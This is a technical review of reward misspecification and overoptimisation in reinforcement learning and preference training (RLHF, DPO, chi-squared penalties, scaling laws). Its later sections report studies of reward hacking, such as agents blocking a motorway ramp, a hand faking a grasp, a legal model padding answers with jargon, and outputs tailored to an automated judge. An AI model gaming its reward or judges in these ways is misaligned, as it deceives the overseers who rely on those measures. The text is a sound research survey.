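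Redistributing reward over next states is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour only for one set of transition probabilities. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.7 under both the true reward and a proxy, or a gamble that leads to X or Y. The true reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, while the proxy gives 10 for X and −9 for Y. In training, X and Y are equally likely, so the gamble is worth 0.5 under both rewards and the safe action is better under both. If the probability of X rises to 52 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.52 under the true reward but 0.88 under the proxy, so an agent that maximises the proxy will now gamble even though the safe action is still better under the true reward.

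In their paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward equivalent to the true one in training can give each action whose transition probabilities change any average reward in the new environment. In the example, rewards of 2,488 for X and −2,487 for Y would still average 0.5 in training, but would average 100 after the change.

As those numbers suggest, a small change in dynamics does great harm only if the rewards are extreme. If a designer limits the proxy's rewards to between −1 and 1, a shift of two percentage points can change an action's average reward by at most 0.04. The theorem doesn't limit the rewards, so it is too pessimistic for many practical cases.

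The danger also depends on the source of the reward. The theorem covers anything that can be calculated from Q-values, including an expert's behaviour. If an expert declines the gamble, we learn only that its average is below 0.7, whereas we can learn how much better X is than Y from someone's comparisons between runs that ended in each. Under the assumptions of Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every transition that is possible in training, but not for impossible ones, which matters if some of those become possible later.

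Watching an expert in several environments also helps, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity this way. In the example, knowing the gamble's average value at both 50 and 52 per cent would determine the rewards for X and Y. A designer could instead make the reward depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. But a learned reward of 0.5 for gambling would then stay the same even if X became certain.

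A learned reward may be flawed even when policies trained on it get good results in training. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward to the true one on transitions from an expert's runs in a small grid world, where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. Policies trained on the learned reward had almost the same returns as policies trained on the true reward, both in this grid world and in a variant with two goals. Yet the learned reward would have encouraged an agent to go to an object that destroyed the goal.

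Distances between rewards involve a related trade-off. A STARC distance calculated for the training environment is zero for the proxy with rewards of 10 and −9, so it does not reveal what happens at 52 per cent. EPIC distinguishes this proxy from the intended reward because it ignores transition probabilities, but this also means it is not sound for a single known environment. A designer who can simulate several plausible environments could calculate a STARC distance in each and use the largest.

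### Optimisation changes the data

Even if the prompts and the environment stay the same, training a policy changes which responses it gives. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one worthless response, which it scores at 1 instead of 0. If the reference policy gives that response once in every 10,000 responses, the reward model's average error is 0.0001. If the policy learns to always give that response, the reward model's average error rises to 1.

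*Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the new policy's responses. A common measure is the *concentrability coefficient* C(π), the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from the new policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy that produced the data. C(π) equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. For the policy that always gives the overrated response, C(π) is 10,000. As noted earlier, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses has an average error of at most ε√C(π) on the new policy's. Here ε is 0.01, so the bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the actual error.

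Guarantees that assume *all-policy concentrability* require the data to cover every policy the model could learn, while those that assume *single-policy concentrability* require the data to cover only one good policy, which is far easier to satisfy. The correlated-proxies bound depends on coverage in a similar way, since it weakens as the chi-squared divergence grows.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

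Song and colleagues' regret bounds also reflect the difference in coverage between DPO and RLHF described earlier. DPO's regret on the KL-regularised objective is at most a constant times ε times the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all policies and responses. For RLHF, the maximum is only over policies whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute value of the reward model's scores.

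DPO has no such limit because its implied reward, β log(π/π₀), is unbounded. Suppose the reference policy only ever produces two of three possible responses, and DPO's implied rewards for those two are each too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy produces each of them e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, times as often as it should. The remaining probability, roughly 10 per cent, goes to the third response, which no one has judged. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, even though the implied reward is almost exactly right on all the data.

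This argument shows that RLHF has an advantage, but not that it is safe, because a small KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios. Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-regularised RLHF cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy.

Ratios between probabilities can also exaggerate the problem, because they ignore generalisation. In an example from Song and colleagues, the reward is linear in two features, and three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The third response's reward therefore equals twice the second's minus the first's, so comparing the first two is enough to judge the third, even if it never appears in the data. A neural network may generalise in a similar way, but a designer cannot assume it will do so correctly.

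### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

A chi-squared penalty makes single-policy concentrability enough. The following argument simplifies the proof that Huang and colleagues give for χPO, their variant of DPO. Suppose training maximises the reward model's average score minus βC(π), and call the resulting policy π̂. Compare it with any other policy π*:

1. The reward model underrates π* by at most ε√C(π*), and the penalty takes off another βC(π*).
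2. The reward model overrates π̂ by at most ε√C(π̂), but the penalty takes off βC(π̂). The first amount exceeds the second by at most ε²/(4β), however far π̂ has moved from the reference policy.
3. Since π̂ has the highest penalised score, its true reward is lower than that of π* by at most ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β).

With the best β, the bound is 2ε√C(π*). If ε is 0.01 and some good policy has a coefficient of 4, the trained policy's reward is at most 0.04 below that policy's. The bound does not depend on the coefficients of other policies. For preference data, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

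A KL penalty fails at step 2 because, for rare responses, it grows far more slowly than C and so cannot offset the possible error. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), existing fast-rate guarantees for KL-regularised learning without *pessimism* need either all-policy concentrability or an amount of data that can grow exponentially with 1/β. Pessimism means lowering the estimated reward wherever data are scarce. The chi-squared penalty has the same effect without a separate estimate of uncertainty.

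An example from Huang and colleagues, here with 1,000 comparisons, shows the difference. The reference policy gives a modest response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times. One of these is worth 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, is worth 0. There is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess which one is valuable. The table shows how much reward each method loses if the learner guesses wrong, compared with always giving the modest response.

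| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.024 |

DPO does best when β is about 0.145, but even then it loses about ten times as much as χPO does at β = 0.05. At the lower β settings, DPO gives the worthless rare response almost every time. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which DPO fails at every β. They show that a popular remedy, adding a term to DPO that rewards imitating the reference policy, does not fix the problem in general.

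In one experiment, χPO and DPO were each used to train a billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO's summaries beat a baseline 56.5 per cent of the time and DPO's beat it 55.8 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. At β = 0.005, the figures were 50.6 and 14.7 per cent. The main practical benefit of χPO was therefore that it tolerated a badly chosen β. This is useful because the best β depends on the coverage of the unknown policy π*. A designer who sets β without knowing that coverage gets a bound that grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

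Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, evaluate policies on the regularised objective itself, so staying near the reference policy counts towards success. They show that with a KL penalty and pessimism, halving the permitted shortfall takes about twice as much data, whereas earlier bounds under single-policy concentrability required four times as much. They also prove that the amount of data must grow with the coverage coefficient. For more strongly curved penalties, such as chi-squared, they need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition.

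That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a chi-squared penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The target is therefore a policy that the data cover fairly well. A designer who cares only about reward would still have to worry about good responses that are missing from the data.

These guarantees for preference data also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. When no scoring of the responses fits the preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that data covering a single policy is not enough. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats, and data about one policy cannot show how it compares with policies missing from the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee for such preferences, but its coefficient multiplies the ratios for the two responses being compared. If each response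 is 100 times as likely under the policies of interest as in the data, the coefficient is 10,000.

### Improving coverage

Coverage depends first on the reference policy, and so on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that pretraining can produce good coverage even when cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, is too large to guarantee anything. Cross-entropy adds up small errors over a whole text, whereas coverage suffers only when the model gives a text far too low a probability. This is encouraging for methods that stay near a reference policy, though the pretraining data may not include the best responses to a given prompt.

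Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly generates responses from the current model, has an annotator compare them, and trains on the results. Each round brings the model closer to the target policy, so the next batch covers that policy better and is more informative.

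They prove that any method limited to the reference policy's responses needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to C/δ² to come within δ of the target policy's parameters. C measures how well the starting policy and others at a similar distance cover the target. If new comparisons are collected in each round, a number proportional to C × log(1/δ) is enough. For δ = 0.01, C is multiplied by 10,000 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second. In their experiments on practical alignment tasks, the method with new comparisons in each round also outperformed ordinary DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

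Even with this gain, the first batch must be about as large as C, so improving a starting policy with very poor coverage still takes a lot of data. The proof also assumes that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the model can represent the target policy. In practice, an AI system often does the comparing, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one annotator's judgments can cause overfitting. New comparisons fill gaps in the data but do not correct an annotator who consistently prefers the wrong thing.

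### Learned rewards that fail to train new policies

A reward model learned from data collected from the policy in training can work only for that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents alongside reward models, using artificial comparisons based on a known true reward. They then froze each reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

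In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. More training made the original agents better and the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, most of the compared behaviour was already good, so the reward model was trained on little of the poor behaviour that a new agent starts with. They suggest that this is why the reward model guided new agents poorly, but they did not test this explanation directly. Longer training did not have this effect in their simpler grid environment.

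That environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left it, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere inside. Some new agents sought out those places and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The five models made different errors where data were scarce, so averaging lowered the mistakenly high scores. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so their performance would not have revealed the problem.

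These experiments used simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at larger scale. The experiments do show that an agent's good performance is weak evidence that the reward used to train it is sound. A developer who plans to reuse a reward with a different model should first test it by training a new policy on it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy. In simulators of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, new policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal. But in the glucose simulator, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as they used during correction.

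## What happens before training reaches the optimum

Developers usually stop training well before it reaches the optimum, and sometimes training gets stuck on the way. A theorem that only identifies the best policy is then of little help. If a proxy ranks all policies as the target does, any training that raises the proxy return also raises the true return, wherever it stops. This doesn't guarantee how fast the return rises, so on a fixed training budget, a model trained on such a proxy can end up worse than one trained on a flawed proxy that speeds up learning.

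### Why training favours common responses

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model and make those with above-average rewards more likely. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified version with one prompt and exact gradients. Each response has a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. If the responses share no features, the logit of response y rises at the rate

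π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the reward for y and V is the model's current average reward. The factor π(y) favours responses that are already common.

Suppose the target rewards for answers A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, as before, and a model gives A 1 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, with the rest spread over many wrong answers worth 0. The average reward is 0.17, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008 and B's at 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126. Because B's logit rises much faster, A's probability falls at first, even though A is the best answer. Once B has almost all the probability, A recovers very slowly, and if A's probability is ten times smaller, the recovery takes about ten times as long.

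If a proxy gives B a score of 0 instead of 0.8, B's logit no longer rises, and A's probability grows from the start. This proxy wrongly treats B as no better than C, but the model learns to give A sooner than it would with the true reward. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error and prove that the time it saves grows without limit as A's starting probability p shrinks.

The saving is smaller in relative terms. In the proof, training on the true reward takes at least p^(−14/13) units of time, up to a constant, and training on the altered reward takes at most p^(−1). The guaranteed ratio is therefore p^(−1/13), which only about triples when A becomes a million times rarer. The error also helps only if the model can learn to give A. If the model is too small to do so, the proxy would have to rank B above C.

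Other errors make little difference. A response that scores below the model's initial average generally does not gain probability, so its exact score hardly matters. Errors on very rare responses are also harmless at first. But Shang and colleagues can guarantee this only for responses below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare response with an inflated score can still become dominant eventually.

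In a test of the theory, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When the model initially found one constraint much easier, half credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. The reverse also happened with some pairs of constraints, so a designer cannot choose between the two rewards just by knowing how likely the model is to satisfy each constraint at the start of training.

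### Reward variance

Training on a proxy that ranks every response correctly can still be slow if the proxy gives similar scores to the responses the model usually produces. Suppose a model gives B and C about half the time each and almost never gives A. With the target rewards, the gap between B's logit and C's grows at a rate of 0.4. With proxy scores of 1, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C, it grows at 0.005, 80 times slower.

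*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect through reward variance, the variance of a reward over the model's own responses. In the example, it is 0.16 for the target and 0.000025 for the proxy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the proxy's reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the proxy. Because the variance depends on the model's responses, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

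Shang and colleagues conclude that errors which preserve the order of policies can slow learning. This needs qualifying for a chat model, because the slow proxy above preserves the order of single responses but not of mixtures of them. A proxy that ranks all mixtures correctly differs from the target only by a constant for each prompt, which does not affect exact policy gradients, and by its scale, which a different learning rate can offset. Shaping with a poor potential is a clearer example of their point.

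Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked all responses in the same order as ArmoRM but compressed the differences between their scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

The sixth proxy had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies, some of which beat direct training on the true reward in the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be slow, so the negative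 correlation does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the flawed proxies and could fall.

Accuracy matters more for best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal there.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to improve the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected responses score below the model's average. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory captures only part of what makes a reward model effective.

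### Imitating successful attempts

Developers also improve a model by collecting many attempts and training it to imitate the successful ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this method. Exact imitation multiplies the probability of each action a by Q(a)/V, where Q(a) is the chance of success after action a and V is the overall chance of success.

Russo defines *action-influence* as the variance of Q(a) across the model's actions, divided by V². In a task with one step, the action-influence equals both the relative gain in the success rate and the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one. The method cannot make the policy worse, but it may barely improve it. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the model chooses them equally often, one round raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

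These guarantees assume that the model imitates true successes. If a proxy decides which attempts count as successes, Russo shows that

(true gain using the proxy) / (true gain using the target) = ρ × √(Ĩ/I).

I is the action-influence under the target and Ĩ is the action-influence under the proxy. ρ is the correlation, across the model's actions, between true and proxy advantages. An action's advantage is how much its chance of success exceeds the average. The formula holds because the true gain using the proxy is the covariance between actions' true and proxy chances of success, divided by the proxy's overall success rate.

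The table applies the formula to the three answers, treating their scores as chances of success. At first, the model gives each answer a third of the time, so its true reward is 0.60.

| Chance of success for A, B, C | ρ | √(Ĩ/I) | True reward after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (target) | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.72 | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.67 |

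A is the best answer in all four rows, and repeated rounds would lead to it in each. The proxy in the second row ranks every mixture correctly, but even wrong answers count as successes half the time, so imitating successes changes little. The proxy in the third row undervalues B, yet one round with it achieves more than one round with the target.

Strengthening a proxy in this way can go too far. Russo considers 100 options, of which one reliably yields a payoff of about 0.9, while the others have payoffs that average 0.5 but vary widely. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes speeds up the shift to the reliable option. But if the threshold is too high, the volatile options pass it more often than the reliable one, and imitating successes lowers the average payoff.

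The result is also relevant to policy gradients, because the first gradient step towards imitating successes has the same direction as an ordinary policy-gradient step. Russo suggests using the size of the policy change to estimate improvement without running the new policy. If training uses a proxy, however, a large change indicates only a large improvement on the proxy.

### Overoptimisation curves

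The best-known measurements of how true reward changes during training come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxies on those labels, and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the change in gold reward:

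- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first term describes the initial improvement and the second describes the growing harm. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

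Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but overoptimised by about the same amount, though they compared only two policy sizes. In their setup, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

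The formula also suggests that updating the proxy during training would help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward is βd log k higher than with one reward model throughout. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for the length of responses did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

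True reward does not always rise and then fall as a flawed proxy is optimised. Khalaf and others studied methods that select among responses and found that it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover (described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi 2026). The formulas of Gao and colleagues therefore summarise particular experiments, and a developer cannot assume that a new proxy will be safe to optimise at first.

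### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of this pattern. They generated small tasks based on grids, trees and random transitions. For each task, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and mixed them in varying proportions to create ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure by allowing the policy less and less randomness. The experiments produced 30,400 data points in all. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That share includes falls of any size and depends on how the researchers generated the tasks and rewards, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail.

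One explanation uses the space of visit counts. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest also raises the true return at first, if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. But the path eventually reaches the edge of the space, where some action has a probability of zero. It then has to follow the edge, and the true return may fall in that new direction.

The earlier proxy, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.85, 0.95 and 0, shows this. Suppose a model gives each answer a third of the time, for a true reward of 0.6. The steepest path up the proxy reward moves probability from C to both A and B, until A has 47 per cent, B has 53 per cent and C has none. The true reward is then 0.89. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if probability moves from A to B, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 0.8, when the model always gives B.

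Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer chooses an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the target. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. Beyond that point, further training would reduce the return on at least one possible target within θ of the proxy.

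In the example, the angle is about 16 degrees, which gives a threshold of about 0.21. The proxy gains 0.74 per unit of distance on the first part of the path and only 0.07 along the edge. The rule therefore stops training at the corner, where the true reward is 0.89. But it would also stop there if the proxy were exactly right, and the designer would then get 0.90 instead of 0.95.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule does not protect against such falls if the designer underestimates the angle, and visit counts take a lot of computation in large environments. The researchers recommend it mainly where a decline must be avoided. They also expect most algorithms to follow a path close to the steepest one. This is uncertain for language models,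 because policy gradients favour responses that are already common.

### More capable agents

A more capable agent can optimise a proxy harder, as can one trained for longer. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. They built nine faulty proxies for simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and the video game Riverraid. Greater capability lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly.

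In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the motorway, and only larger ones found the ramp-blocking strategy described earlier. In a second traffic task, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, training on a faulty proxy first raised the true reward, then lowered it as training continued.

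The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of these settings, including several where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The abrupt changes are more informative because they show that steady improvement in smaller agents does not guarantee that a larger one will be safe. They also tested methods that flag a suspicious policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Each method did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

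### One flaw under three kinds of optimisation

Where a proxy's flaw lies can matter more than how a developer optimises the proxy. Wahi compares simplified models of weight training, best-of-n selection and prompt changes in an exact calculation with five possible outputs and no language model. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy gives its highest scores to two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, while the other gives its highest score to a worthless output that the policy produces half the time. The table shows the true reward at each method's strongest setting.

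| Method | Flaw on rare outputs | Flaw on a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Prompt changes | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limit on prompt changes gives some protection when the flaw affects rare outputs, but almost none when it affects a common one. With a common output, stopping weight training or selection early would only reduce the damage, because the true reward falls from the start. The figures do not show that any method is safer in practice, since each depends on arbitrary limits and real prompts do not change behaviour in such a simple way.

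Wahi also reports a case from a deployed system. A prompt change that adopted an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### A proxy for legal expertise

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme example with a real language model. They trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent, the level of chance, to 7.2 per cent. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent, which accounts for the whole decline in accuracy.

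Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under this reward, a model loses no reward by never answering. But their experiment limited responses to 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer last. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the model filled the available space, and the limit may have cut off many responses before the answer. A test with a higher limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering. The model got 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it did answer right, but that sample is too small to establish whether its legal reasoning had changed. The experiment also used only one training run.

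Stopping early would have given little protection. Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions was 50 per cent after 15 training steps and had fallen to 33 per cent after 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. A score the researchers designed to detect reward hacking did not help either. It depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it was near its maximum for almost every response.

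### When the target is another proxy

Sahoo and Shenk could compare the model's answers with known correct ones, but most experiments on preference training have no such answers. Gao and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Shang and colleagues all used a reward model as the true reward. When its score falls, the experiment shows that two automated measures have diverged, but it doesn't show whether people would also find the responses worse.

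Suppose the gold score is true quality plus an error S, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a further error E. Comparing the two scores can reveal the harm from optimising E, but not the harm from optimising S, which they share. If both reward models give too high a score to long answers, for example, both scores may rise while the answers get worse. The gold score can also fall without any loss of quality if the gold model gives too low a score to a new but useful style of response.

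Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the same camera angle would have contained the same mistake, but a sensor in the hand could have revealed it.

A precisely defined target can still be the wrong one. In Pan and colleagues' glucose task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin, so the researchers counted the result as a failure. That judgement is reasonable for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cares more about health might prefer the larger agents.

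OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes behaviour that real users encountered, so it is strong evidence that the problem occurs outside artificial experiments. But without an independent measure of quality at each stage of training, such reports from deployed systems cannot establish when further optimisation began to do harm, or whether stopping earlier would have prevented it.
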